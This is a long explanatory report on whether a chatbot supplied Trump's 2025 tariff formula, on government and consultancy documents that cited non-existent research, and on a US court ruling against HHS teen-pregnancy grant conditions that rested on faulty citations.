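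Even with a good result on that test, the chatbot and the official might have reached the same idea separately. Gizmodo's *Did Trump Use ChatGPT to Determine Disastrous New Tariffs* points out that chatbots imitate what is often posted online, so a match may only show that the idea was already in circulation. Dividing the deficit by imports is also simple enough for a person to think of in a minute without a chatbot.

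The first journalists to test the chatbots were careful not to claim that one had produced the formula. The Verge wrote that it did not know whether Trump's team had used an AI tool, and Computing wrote that "we can't know". Later writers were less careful. On 4 April, *Trump's tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why* (Roberts, 2025) called AI use "the best guess so far". A week later, the lawyer Michael Rosen, writing in the Washington Examiner, criticised administration researchers "who apparently queried LLMs" for failing to check the results. His evidence was the same chatbot replies and a denial he found unconvincing.

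### The denial

On the CBS programme *Face the Nation* on 6 April, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, denied using AI. The host, Margaret Brennan, had asked him about the 10 per cent tariff on the Heard and McDonald Islands, a territory near Antarctica with penguins and no permanent human residents. The Hill's *Lutnick says Trump tariffs on uninhabited islands prevent other countries from using* quotes the exchange. "Did you use AI to generate this?" she asked. "No. No," Lutnick replied. "Look, the idea is that there are no countries left off."

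CBS News' *Howard Lutnick says AI wasn't used to calculate Trump's tariffs* treats this as a denial about the tariffs in general. In context, Brennan's question and Lutnick's explanation were both about the list of territories. A chatbot could have compiled the list without producing the formula, or the reverse. Lutnick's explanation was also not quite accurate, since the list left off Russia and a few other countries.

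Lutnick's denial is weak evidence that no chatbot supplied the formula. He was in the meetings where Trump settled the tariffs, so he might have known if one had, but he would also have had a strong reason to deny it.

### How Trump chose the formula

The Washington Post's *Inside President Trump’s whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (2025) is the fullest early account. Its reporters spoke to over a dozen officials and outsiders, and left some of them unnamed. The Post reports that aides from several agencies spent weeks preparing options for setting each country's rate, but that Trump personally chose the deficit formula instead. It says he settled on the final plan at about 1 p.m. on 2 April, less than three hours before he announced it.

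The Post could not establish who had proposed that option. It noted "striking similarities" to a method that Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, had published during the first term, but did not name the publication. One candidate is a report on the page of Navarro's website titled *The United States Reciprocal Trade Act*, about a 2019 bill, but it doesn't fit well. Navarro's summary describes "mirror" tariffs, under which the United States would charge a country the same rate that the country charges on American goods. A mirror tariff on Indonesia would therefore depend on Indonesia's tariffs, not on the trade balance. Either the Post meant a different publication or the resemblance is looser than the newspaper suggested.

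There is better evidence that Navarro argued for this kind of formula in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Weighed Even Bigger Tariffs in Push by China Hawk Navarro* (2025) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that he urged Trump to adopt either a 25 per cent tax on all imports or a "reciprocal" formula based on trade deficits. Semafor's *Team Tariff vs Team Econ* instead reports that Navarro favoured universal tariffs and Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, favoured reciprocal ones. Both reports could be right if Hassett wanted some kind of reciprocal tariff and Navarro would accept one only if it was based on trade deficits, but that is a guess.

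Herald Business' *New York Times White House reporters publish 'Regime Change'* summarises a 2026 book by two New York Times reporters, Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan. According to the book, Trump worked out the rates with Navarro in rough calculations shortly before the announcement, and when the criticism began, he blamed Navarro and called the results his "stupid numbers".

The book also describes a meeting on 26 March at which Trump rejected the trade office's figures for the tariffs that other countries charge, which he thought were too low. He told an aide, Natalie Harp, to "Google it" and bring him "the real numbers". He was asking for foreign tariff rates, not a formula, so the scene is not evidence of AI use, though people could easily mistake it for that.

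These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, and officials who wanted to distance themselves from the tariffs had a motive to name Navarro. Still, Bloomberg's report and the book both link him to the deficit approach, and the Post independently saw his influence in it.

### Nobody claims the formula

The officials who spoke on the record mostly attributed the formula to others in the administration. On 2 April the White House credited the Council of Economic Advisers, and Navarro later did the same. On 3 April Hassett said the US Trade Representative had "looked at where the trade deficits were and adjusted the tariffs". On 7 April Stephen Miran, the council's chair, said the formula had been "suggested by someone else in the administration", according to AEI. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said, "I wasn't involved in the calculations of the numbers," according to Rolling Stone's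 *‘Economically Indefensible’*. An unnamed senior official told the magazine that it was "not my department" and that the formula "may not have been the best version".

Senator Raphael Warnock asked the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in writing whether he or his office had been involved in developing the formula. Greer replied in the U.S. Senate's *Questions for the Record* (2025) that the process was "deliberative", a word US officials use for internal discussions they want to keep confidential. He added that his office had published a description of the formula "on behalf of the White House". Greer neither confirmed nor denied involvement, but his reply suggests that the trade office may have written the technical note to explain a decision somebody else had made.

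In *Will Malignant Stupidity Kill the World Economy?*, the economist Paul Krugman writes that the policy looks like the work of a junior staffer with a couple of hours' notice, and that the note reads like a bluff by a student who hadn't done the reading. He also mentions the ChatGPT theory, as an even worse possibility. A rushed staffer could have used a chatbot for the note, the formula, both or neither.

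The fact that officials blamed each other doesn't help much in deciding between these explanations, because they would avoid taking responsibility for a widely mocked formula whether it came from a chatbot, Navarro or a junior economist. Miran's remark comes closest to being informative because he said that a person suggested the formula, but that person could still have got it from a chatbot.

### How much should the match count?

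The numbers in this rough calculation are invented for illustration. Suppose that, before seeing any chatbot replies, someone put the chance that the formula came from a chatbot at 10 per cent. Suppose also that a match like the one people found is twice as likely if a chatbot was the source as if it wasn't.

In 100 such cases, a chatbot would be the source in 10. If the replies match in 8 of those 10 (80 per cent) and in 36 of the other 90 (40 per cent), there are 44 matches. A chatbot was the source in 8 of those 44, or about 18 per cent. The match therefore raises the probability that a chatbot supplied the formula from 10 to about 18 per cent, but it is still much more likely that none did.

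Both starting numbers are debatable. The administration was promoting AI for government work, and one federal agency had launched a chatbot for its staff the month before, so a person might reasonably start at 30 per cent instead of 10, which gives 46 per cent. Somebody who doubts that officials would think of the ratio themselves might say that the match is five times more likely with a chatbot than without one, which raises the original 10 per cent to 36. The match would have to be nine times more likely to raise 10 per cent to an even chance.

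The chatbots' replies seem to justify only about doubling the odds that a chatbot was the source, because a person could easily reach the same ratio and many of the replies came from leading questions. That raises the estimate from 10 per cent to 18. If the reporting on Navarro is half as likely when a chatbot was the source as when one wasn't, it brings the estimate back to 10. The reporting doesn't rule out a chatbot, because Navarro or anyone working for him could have asked one.

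Chat logs, early drafts or a statement from whoever proposed the formula would be far stronger evidence than the evidence available now, but none has become public.

### The options Trump passed over

Whatever the source of the formula, the administration had plenty of expert work to choose from. In February, the White House sent its memorandum *Reciprocal Trade and Tariffs* (2025) to the treasury and commerce secretaries, the trade representative and other senior officials. Its *Report to the President on the America First Trade Policy* (2025), from the day before the tariff announcement, refers to 24 workstreams.

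According to The Washington Post, staff at the trade office spent weeks calling American companies operating abroad to learn what obstacles they faced in each country. Other officials studied how foreign policies, including currency practices, affected trade with the United States. People familiar with the work said it produced many approaches more sophisticated than the one Trump picked. A senior official described the options as interchangeable, so that Trump could pick the ones he wanted.

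Trump's advisers left him to judge the merits. The Post found remarkably little dissent. According to Herald Business' summary of the book, Trump dismissed data from Greer's office, and Greer stayed silent even though Lutnick pressed him to speak. If a chatbot did supply the formula, it was adopted because the president was free to choose it over weeks of his own staff's work. He could just as easily have chosen an adviser's rough arithmetic, so a ban on chatbots in the White House would not have limited that freedom.

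A week before the tariff announcement, India's government said it would scrap a 6 per cent tax on foreign companies' advertising revenue, one of the digital measures that American officials had complained about. An approach that looked at each country's policies could have given India some credit for this, but the formula had no term for it, and India got a tariff of 26 per cent.

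## Which official documents have cited research that does not exist?

The best-documented cases of official documents citing non-existent research are two South African policy papers, the White House's 2025 report on children's health, reports from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and two reports that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for governments in Australia and Canada. A US judge has also found that the federal health department built its teen-pregnancy policy on non-existent citations, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). The trade office's tariff note, by contrast, cited real economics papers, though its critics argued about what those papers meant.

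### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy has the fullest public record, because members of parliament questioned the people responsible. The draft set out national priorities for AI and proposed seven new institutions, including a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board and an insurance fund to compensate people harmed by AI. It was not binding, but the government planned to finalise it within about a year and then issue regulations and strategies for individual industries.

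The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies began work on the policy in 2024 and took it through many versions, according to The Citizen's *Minister Malatsi takes the heat after reports of using fake, made-up research*. By February 2026 the draft had a certificate under the government's system for assessing a policy's social and economic effects, and groups of directors-general, the civil servants who run the departments, had agreed to it. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, described both approvals at the time and took them as a sign that the policy was ready for public scrutiny.

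Cabinet approved the draft for comment on 25 March. The department published it on 10 April in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal, and gave the public until 10 June to respond, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

The document ran to 86 pages and listed 67 references. On 24 April a civil-rights group called Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems in it. The next day News24 reported that at least six of the references were fictitious, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. The six either named journals that do not exist or credited real journals with articles they had never published. TechCentral reported that several of the supposed authors had never written on the topics.

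News24 also asked the journals, and editors at *AI & Society*, the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* and the *South African Journal of Philosophy* each replied that their journal had never published the articles, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Appoints Independent Panel to Rebuild Draft AI Policy*. An editor's reply is better evidence than a failed search because an editor can check the journal's own issues, while a search can miss a real article if the title is misspelt or the index is poor.

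Six references are about 9 per cent of the 67 listed. Most accounts give six as a minimum, and the other 61 are not necessarily sound. Malatsi later told MPs that the number was "at least up to a maximum of six", according to iAfrica's transcription, a phrase that could mean either a minimum or a maximum.

When News24 asked for evidence that the articles existed, the department at first replied that it was looking into "minor referencing discrepancies" and that these did not affect the policy's substance or direction. Khusela Diko, who chairs the parliamentary committee on communications, told Malatsi to withdraw the draft immediately and to stop looking for a "scape-bot".

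Malatsi withdrew the draft on the evening of Sunday 26 April, 16 days after publication. In his statement, which Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* reproduces, he called the failure "not a mere technical issue" and said it had compromised the draft's credibility. An internal enquiry had by then confirmed that News24 was right about the references, so the minister and his department agreed on the facts, but they drew opposite conclusions from them within a couple of days.

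Formally withdrawing South Africa's draft AI policy took longer. The government announced on 5 June that Cabinet had approved the withdrawal, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). A Gazette notice dated 12 June made it official, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). iAfrica describes this as the first time any government has formally withdrawn an official document over AI fabrications.

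### How the references got into the draft

On 26 May, members of Diko's committee asked Malatsi and his officials how the document had got through drafting, internal review and publication. Malatsi admitted to a "massive oversight" and said internal checks had not found the problem before News24 did, as Zawya's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* reports.

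The department had suspended two officials. Its director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told the committee that both had since acknowledged using ChatGPT while editing the document, which they had not disclosed at the time. In April, Malatsi had only inferred that a model was responsible. The officials' acknowledgement is stronger evidence, but MPs heard it from their superior, and it covers editing the document, not writing the reference list.

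Jordan-Dyani gave a different explanation for the list itself. She said officials had worked from a Chilean document, which they had to translate from Spanish, and that the references came from it. When the chair asked whether she meant that false references from Chile had ended up in South African policy, she would not confirm it and said the investigation was continuing.

At least three explanations fit both statements. The Chilean document may already have contained false references, which the officials copied without looking them up. A chatbot may have garbled real references while translating them, and a search for the English version of a Spanish title can easily find nothing. Or ChatGPT may have added new references during the editing, in which case the false references have little to do with the Chilean document.

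It seems most likely that a chatbot invented the references, in one country or the other, but the department has not published the evidence that would settle the question. Translation alone doesn't explain the errors well. It could change an article's title, but it should not change the journal to one that never published the article. It would also be a little surprising for a Chilean policy document to cite the *South African Journal of Philosophy*.

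The people giving these accounts also had reasons to prefer them. The suspended officials were facing disciplinary hearings, and editing sounds more innocent than asking a chatbot for sources. The department also had a reason, because it would look better if the problem had started in Chile.

Some MPs doubted that two people alone could explain a failure that had passed through so many stages. Malatsi agreed, saying that the department had "a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". He and Jordan-Dyani said that using AI was not in itself misconduct. They objected that the officials had not disclosed it and that nobody had checked the sources. ITWeb reported that the committee was still dissatisfied after the hearing.

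Malatsi returned to the subject at a technology conference in September. Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that he said his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback to the department from the first draft onwards. If so, his side gave several rounds of feedback on the policy without anyone looking up its references.

Jordan-Dyani said in May that the investigation was in its final stages and that the department planned to finish it within 60 days. The department does not appear to have published the result.

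### The redraft

To restore confidence in the policy, Malatsi appointed a panel of seven unpaid outside experts, chaired by Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand. The panel reviews the policy's positions, evidence and references and recommends changes, while the department continues to do the writing. At the May hearing, Malatsi said the government did not have the ability to lead on such a subject by itself.

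The timetable has slipped repeatedly. In May the department planned to publish the new draft for comment in January 2027. In July an official still hoped to take it to Cabinet in November, with January as a fallback. By September, Malatsi was aiming to submit it to Cabinet by the end of the financial year in March. At the end of October, Whitehead (2026), in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, reported that the public would not see the draft before March. The six false references have therefore delayed the policy by at least 11 months, although some of the later slippage may have other causes.

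The law firm Fasken points out that South Africa's 2024 framework on AI, the basis for the withdrawn draft policy, remains in place. Its lawyers therefore expected the policy's direction to stay much the same.

They were partly right. Jeanette Morwane, the official in charge of the redraft, said in July that "the principles and vision of the policy remains intact", according to TechCentral's *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*. But she also said the new version would give industries guidelines and leave them to write their own AI strategies, and that the department was reconsidering the seven proposed institutions.

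Those changes reflect objections to the draft's policies rather than to its false references. Diko told TechCentral that MPs wanted the government to strengthen its existing regulators instead of creating new bodies. The investor Stafford Masie had attacked the draft for over-regulation before anyone reported a problem with its sources. The scandal reopened a document that Cabinet had already approved for comment, which gave these critics a second chance to influence it before publication.

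### The Home Affairs white paper

Four days after Malatsi withdrew the AI policy, South Africa's Department of Home Affairs suspended a senior official over the Revised White Paper on Citizenship, Immigration and Refugee Protection. A white paper is a government's formal statement of policy, which it usually issues before changing the law. This one was much further along than the AI policy, since the department had already consulted the public and Cabinet had approved it about a month earlier.

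The white paper proposes to stop people from claiming asylum in South Africa if they have already received protection in another country or travelled through a designated safe one. It would also replace a naturalisation system based largely on length of residence with one based on merit. The Citizen's *SA advances immigration reform as border deportations exceed 35 000* lists both among the white paper's most significant changes.

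According to *A for artificial* (Mokwena, 2026), News24 examined the paper's 148 references and found problems with 102 of them, or 69 per cent. Some of the academic titles were fictitious, and News24 could not trace some of the reports from the details given. Others were real works cited with the wrong authors or dates. The published accounts don't include a count for each group.

Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026) notes that News24 told the department about the errors. In its statement, *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, the department called them apparent AI "hallucinations", the common term for a model's fabrications. It suspended a chief director on 30 April and said that on the following Monday it would suspend a director involved in the drafting. The evidence that a model was used is the department's initial review and the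 pattern of errors. Neither official appears to have confirmed it publicly.

The department also hired two law firms, one to run the disciplinary process and the other to review every policy document the department had produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The review covers three and a half years of documents and could show how often this had happened before. Its findings do not appear to be public.

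Home Affairs withdrew the reference list but kept the white paper. It said that the text never cites the references, so somebody had apparently generated the list and attached it afterwards. On this account, the false references could not have affected the proposals, which came from work across departments and public consultation.

That is probably correct, but if the text never cites the 148 works, then the genuine ones did not support the proposals either. Readers who took the list as a sign of research were then misled about more than the 102 entries. The department also said that the text "continues to accurately reflect the government's position", which would be true of any policy the government still holds, however weak the evidence for it. That statement does not establish whether the paper's factual claims are right, and deleting the list makes those claims harder to check.

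The government has continued with the policy. In June a minister in the Presidency listed Cabinet's approval of the white paper among the measures against illegal migration, according to SAnews' *Presidency outlines measures to address illegal migration* (2026). allAfrica's *South Africa* reports that in October the same minister defended the principle that refugees should seek asylum in the first safe country they reach.

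The South African government withdrew its draft AI policy, which had at least six known false references, but kept a white paper on visas with around a hundred bad ones. There are some reasonable grounds for this. A draft still open for comment is easier to withdraw than a policy Cabinet has settled, and the department could remove the white paper's reference list without changing the text. Embarrassment probably mattered too, since references invented by a chatbot damage the credibility of a policy on governing AI more than that of a policy on visas.

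### The White House health report

The White House's MAHA report relied on its references more than the South African white paper did. The report, the administration's assessment of why so many American children have chronic illnesses, cited sources for particular claims, such as the figure on asthma drugs that it credited to Harold Farber, so removing one of these citations leaves a claim without support.

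A week after the report came out in May 2025, NOTUS reported that seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist and that the report misdescribed some real studies. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, attributed the errors to "formatting issues", and the administration posted a corrected version within hours, according to iAfrica.

The formatting explanation doesn't fit the errors. Bad formatting can break a link, drop an author's name or misplace a volume number, but it can't produce an article that its supposed author never wrote, and it doesn't affect whether a real study supports the sentence that cites it. It also doesn't explain the "oaicite" strings in some of the web addresses, which are still the best technical evidence of model use in any of these cases.

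The health department said that the substance of the report had not changed. References can be deleted or replaced in a few hours, but that is hardly enough time to reconsider whether the sentences they supported are true, especially on a subject as disputed as the overuse of medicines in children.

### ENISA's threat reports

ENISA's case is the mildest of these. The agency publishes reports on who is attacking European computer systems and how, and in 2025 two of them contained bad references. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a public university in Germany, found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were incorrect, or about 5 per cent. The magazine *Der Spiegel* published the story.

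iAfrica writes that ENISA admitted the reports were "riddled with AI-hallucinated sources". The agency's own explanation was narrower, since it spoke of human errors and of minor editorial changes made with AI. It is also unclear how many of the 26 footnotes point to something that never existed. A web address can be wrong although the page it was meant to lead to is real, and some of the known errors are of that type. In such a case the reader can't check the claim, but the claim may still be well founded.

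Even so, bad links are a serious fault in a report like this, because the claim that a particular foreign group was behind an attack usually rests on work by a security company or another agency. A reader who cannot access that work has to trust ENISA. Chiara Gallese, a researcher in AI law, blamed the agency's process, which in her view lacked a compulsory verification step and a clear rule on using AI.

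ENISA kept its findings and, to judge by its change log, corrected only the references.

### Reports written by consultants

False references can also enter government documents through commissioned reports. Officials do not supervise the people who write these reports and may not know whether those people used a language model. If false references are found later, the government can use the contract to demand corrections or ask for its money back.

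The best-known example is Deloitte's review of welfare penalties, written for Australia's employment department. Academics said in August 2025 that it contained fake references and invented quotations. In a September email to the finance department, Deloitte admitted that generative AI had led to errors in "certain citations", meaning footnotes and reference-list entries. This is the clearest admission of cause in any of the six cases.

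The email's wording covers only part of the complaint. An invented quotation in the body of a report forms part of its argument, so it is more than a citation error. Deloitte published a corrected version, and the department said the recommendations had not changed.

Deloitte refunded part of its fee, probably a good deal less than the $290,000 out of $440,000 that iAfrica reports. At the time, 440,000 Australian dollars were worth roughly 290,000 US dollars, and a Torre News headline gave "$290k" as the price of the whole report. iAfrica's two figures are therefore probably the same contract price in two currencies.

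The other Deloitte report was a 526-page plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador to deal with a shortage of nurses and doctors. iAfrica gives its price as $1.2 million without naming the currency. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, the plan cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. The Independent, a local news outlet, exposed them in November 2025, about six months after the plan became public.

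A false reference is harder to spot when it names real researchers. A reader who looks up the author finds a specialist in the right field and may well check no further. The named researchers are most likely to notice, but they have no particular reason to read a provincial staffing plan. This may help explain why these references lasted months, while those in the MAHA report, which had a national audience, lasted a week.

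Deloitte said that it had used AI only to support a small number of citations in the Canadian report, not to write it, and that it stood by the report's recommendations. It reissued the report with corrections, and the government has since required bidders to disclose any planned use of AI.

Deloitte's statement that it used a model only for citations shouldn't be very reassuring, because models are known to invent citations. A consultant who needs a model to find support for a recommendation may also have made the recommendation before reading the research. That is not always wrong, since experienced people know things they cannot immediately source. But a client who pays for an evidence-based plan would want to know which recommendations came from evidence and which from experience.

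KPMG, another large consultancy, has had the same problem as Deloitte. In June 2026, GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, examined the 45 references in a KPMG report about AI agents. Only five accurately cited real sources, according to TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*. The rest ranged from entirely invented works to real ones with distorted titles or authors. GPTZero argued that a model must have produced these references, because a person would not keep paraphrasing titles or mistaking topics for authors.

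GPTZero benefits commercially from findings like this, but anyone with the report can repeat GPTZero's count. KPMG published the report under its own name and no government commissioned it, so it is not an official document. It matters here because officials and other consultants cite the big firms' publications, and a false reference in one of them can reach a government report even if nobody in government uses a chatbot.

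### Did the governments keep their conclusions?

Five of the six documents kept their conclusions after the references were found to be false. The table treats each Deloitte report as a document of the government that paid for it.

| Document | Errors found | Evidence of model use | What happened to the document | Conclusions kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, draft AI policy | At least 6 of 67 references fictitious | Officials acknowledged using ChatGPT in editing, according to their superior | Withdrawn after 16 days; redraft not public before March 2027 | Principles yes; new institutions under reconsideration |
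| South Africa, immigration white paper | 102 of 148 references false, wrong or untraceable | Department's initial review; pattern of errors | Reference list withdrawn, text kept | Yes |
| United States, MAHA report | Seven sources that do not appear to exist; others misdescribed | "oaicite" in web addresses | Corrected within hours | Yes |
| European Union, ENISA threat report | 26 of 492 footnotes incorrect | Agency admitted minor AI edits; pattern of errors | References corrected | Yes |
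| Australia, welfare compliance review | Fake references and quotations | Deloitte confirmed that AI use caused errors | Corrected, with a partial refund | Yes |
| Newfoundland and Labrador, health staffing plan | Several fake studies under real names | Deloitte said it used AI for some citations | Corrected | Yes |

It can be sensible to keep a conclusion after its cited source turns out not to exist. Other evidence may support it, as Home Affairs says its consultations do. Some policies also rest mainly on values, and no study could show whether citizenship ought to depend on merit or on years of residence. That excuse is weaker for the MAHA report and the health staffing plan, because they make claims about the causes of illness and the supply of nurses, which research can support or contradict.

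Outsiders can't tell whether anyone rechecked an unchanged conclusion. A government could show this by listing each claim that had relied on a false source and what now supports it. South Africa's AI policy comes closest, since the expert panel is supposed to reassess the evidence as well as the references. It is also the only case where the government decided to stop and start again, and the only one where the content now looks likely to change.

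None of the six cases shows that a false reference changed a government's decision. In most of them, the organisation says it used the model only for references or editing. If this is true, the false sources had little opportunity to influence anything, but an organisation would prefer people to believe this, and outsiders don't have the drafts to check it. The intelligence report on the Chinese ship is a more direct example of a model's error affecting what officials did, if CNN's unnamed sources were right, but that error was a misidentified cargo, not a false citation.

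## What happens when a policy built on such citations is challenged in court?

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set new conditions for its teen-pregnancy grants. It supported them with seven citations, most of which were wrong. Two counties and two non-profits sued, and on 19 August a federal judge temporarily blocked the policy, finding it probably unlawful. He remarked on the citations, but he had several other reasons and would very likely have blocked the policy even if every citation had been accurate.

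### Two kinds of grant

Congress created the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program in 2009 and gave it $101 million for 2026. The money is for "medically accurate and age appropriate programs that reduce teen pregnancy". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) describes how Congress divided it, after setting some aside for support work:

- Tier 1 gets 75 per cent. It pays grantees to replicate programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation".
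- Tier 2 gets 25 per cent. It pays for developing and testing new approaches, and those that work can later qualify for Tier 1.

In a separate item of the same law, Congress provided $35 million for programmes that teach only abstinence.

On 23 June HHS published a funding notice for each tier. Both notices required grantees to teach "sexual risk avoidance", meaning abstinence, and "body literacy", which HHS defined as "the ability to understand how the body functions in a state of health". Grantees also had to avoid content that "normalizes" sexual activity among minors. Three days later HHS cancelled nearly all the existing grants, which had two years left. Education Week (2026) reports more than 50 cancelled programmes.

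Body literacy fitted Tier 1 badly. HHS wrote of a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide", and a witness for the plaintiffs swore that she could find no programme that met the new conditions. If nobody has run such a programme, grantees have no proven model to replicate. HHS offered the articles in the footnotes in place of an evaluated programme. Tier 2 is for untested ideas, but HHS still needed a reason to make every grantee test the same one.

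### The seven citations

On 4 July a legal assistant at Democracy Forward, which represents three of the plaintiffs, searched for the seven articles. Kate Talmor, one of its lawyers, described the search in a sworn declaration that accompanied Democracy Forward's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

| Article cited by HHS | What the search found |
|---|---|
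| Hall and others, on factors in unintended pregnancy (2012) | No such article in the journal issue or on Hall's CV |
| Klaus, on abstinence and teen fertility awareness (2004) | No such article in the supposed publisher's online library |
| Polis and Zabin, "Missed Conception" (2012) | A similar title by the same authors in a different journal |
| Manhart and others, on overlapping sexual partners "Among Adolescents" (2011) | A similar title in a different journal, about adults aged 18 to 39 |
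| Sinai and others, on fertility-awareness methods (2012) | A similar title in a different journal |
| O'Donnell, on health promotion (2009) | Found as cited |
| Hebert-Beirne and others, on a pelvic health curriculum (2017) | Found as cited |

Talmor wrote that the first two "appear to be completely made up", and the plaintiffs dropped "appear" in their brief, calling them "simply made up". The evidence is stronger for Hall than for Klaus. HHS placed Hall's article on pages 1 to 8 of a journal issue whose print articles start at page 388. Klaus's supposed publisher is the Life Issues Institute, an anti-abortion group, and a 2004 pamphlet could have disappeared from its website. But the assistant also checked the publications of a real Dr Hanna Klaus and found no similar title, so the article probably never existed.

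Klaus's article might have been the most useful of the seven if it had existed. Only its title mentions "behavior outcomes" from teaching teenagers about fertility, which is roughly the evidence a Tier 1 programme needs. The pelvic health study is real, but it measured what girls knew.

The other three combine a fabricated citation with a real article that, the plaintiffs argued, didn't support HHS's decision. They explained the mismatch for only two of the articles. HHS cited Manhart on how adolescents make sexual decisions, but her article is about adults. It cited Sinai for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to stay abstinent, but that article reviews how well fertility-awareness methods work for family planning.

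The change to Manhart's title is suspicious because it makes a study of adults look relevant to teenagers. A model asked to support a specific point might well make that change, but so might a careless or dishonest person.

### What counts as arbitrary and capricious

The plaintiffs sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that lets US courts set aside "arbitrary and capricious" agency decisions. In a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court listed four ways an agency can fail this test:

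- It relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem.
- It gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it.
- It reached a decision too implausible to be a difference of opinion or the product of expertise.

An agency must also explain its decisions. If it reverses an earlier policy, it has to acknowledge the change, give good reasons and consider the people who relied on the old policy, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better. A judge considers only the reasons the agency gave when it decided, and may not replace the agency's judgment with their own.

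### The ruling of 19 August

The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that holds while a case continues. To get one, they had to show that they would probably win, that they would suffer irreparable harm without it, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favoured them. HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* notes that such a ruling doesn't decide who wins the case.

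In *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper granted the motion in part. He barred HHS from implementing the new policy until he makes a final ruling, but he did not restore the cancelled grants. HealthDay's headline could therefore mislead readers. K-12 Dive correctly reported that the grants stayed cancelled.

Cooper was unsure whether he had the power to restore the grants. Contract claims against the federal government for more than $10,000 belong in a different court, the Court of Federal Claims, and judges disagree about whether grant agreements like these are contracts. One plaintiff, the sex-education non-profit SIECUS, had no such agreement, so it could probably bring its claim before Cooper. But its main loss was membership dues, and he did not consider that loss irreparable. The three plaintiffs that had suffered serious enough harm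 may have been in the wrong court.

Cooper found the policy likely arbitrary and capricious on several grounds:

- HHS had not defined terms such as "normalize", "gender ideology" and "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), so grantees could only guess what was allowed.
- It required abstinence education everywhere without addressing evidence that abstinence-only teaching generally doesn't work. Congress had also funded such teaching separately.
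- It required body literacy with almost no evidence that this prevents pregnancy.
- It cancelled one grant partly for failing to warn of risks including later infertility, and had apparently not considered a large body of evidence that birth control does not cause it.
- It seemed to forbid discussion of teenagers having sex in a programme meant to change their sexual behaviour.
- It cut the grant period from five years to two, although it had earlier said that a shorter period would not give grantees enough time, and it did not acknowledge the reversal.

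He also thought parts of the policy appeared to violate the funding law itself, but left that question for later. He did not rule on the plaintiffs' free-speech claim.

### How much the citations mattered

Cooper's 61-page opinion addresses the citations in one sentence and a supporting reference. He wrote that the notices "(remarkably)" cited studies that appear not to exist or not to support the claims they were cited for, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He then quoted a count by Talmor, a lawyer for one side, of two invented articles and three misattributed ones. HealthDay wrongly credits that count to Cooper.

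Cooper did not find that HHS used a language model. The word "hallmark" describes the kind of error. Democracy Forward went slightly further, arguing that the errors made it "reasonable to infer" AI use. Five of the seven citations were bad, which is a striking pattern, but there is no admission or technical trace of AI use. Cooper did not need to settle this, because the test concerns an agency's reasons, not how it drafted them. Crosscheck's statement that a judge found the policy to be built on non-existent citations is therefore too strong.

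The case against body literacy is nearly as strong without the sentence on citations. It still rests on HHS's own remark that standards are nearly absent, the unrebutted testimony that no suitable programme exists, and the lack of any explanation for imposing the idea on all Tier 2 grantees. The other grounds don't involve the seven articles.

An earlier case also suggests that the citations weren't decisive. In July 2025, HHS issued a policy notice for the same programme with many of the same conditions. Judge Beryl Howell struck it down that October because it was vague and gave no reasoned explanation. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Cuts Trump HHS Teen Pregnancy Prevention Grant Conditions* (2025), she said its requirements rested on preferences "contrived out of thin air".

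The bad citations probably deprived HHS of a defence. If it had cited seven sound studies linking body literacy to fewer pregnancies, it could have argued that it had weighed the evidence and reached a view that a judge should respect.

### The department's defence

HHS argued mainly that the court should not hear the case, or most of it. It said that claims about the cancelled grants were contract claims. It called the plaintiffs "bystanders" to the new notices, since none had applied for the new money when they sued. It also argued that the notices were not final decisions, because the department had not yet chosen any grantees. It said that Congress had left the choice of criteria to the department. Cooper left the contract question open and rejected the other three arguments.

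HHS said that a full discussion of the policy was "not possible in this emergency posture". *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion* (2026) describes HHS as promising that a later review of the record would show careful decision-making. This argument has some merit, since five weeks passed between the lawsuit and the ruling, and Cooper acknowledged that he had not seen the full record and might change his mind. The record could contain real studies that were never cited in the footnotes. But the opinion does not mention HHS trying to defend the seven citations, and HHS would not have needed the full record to produce the missing articles.

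At the hearing, the department's lawyer said that not every programme had to cover abstinence or body literacy and that grantees could discuss teenage sex in an age-appropriate way. Cooper thought these qualifications might be sensible, but they came from the lawyer, and HHS had written the opposite in the notices.

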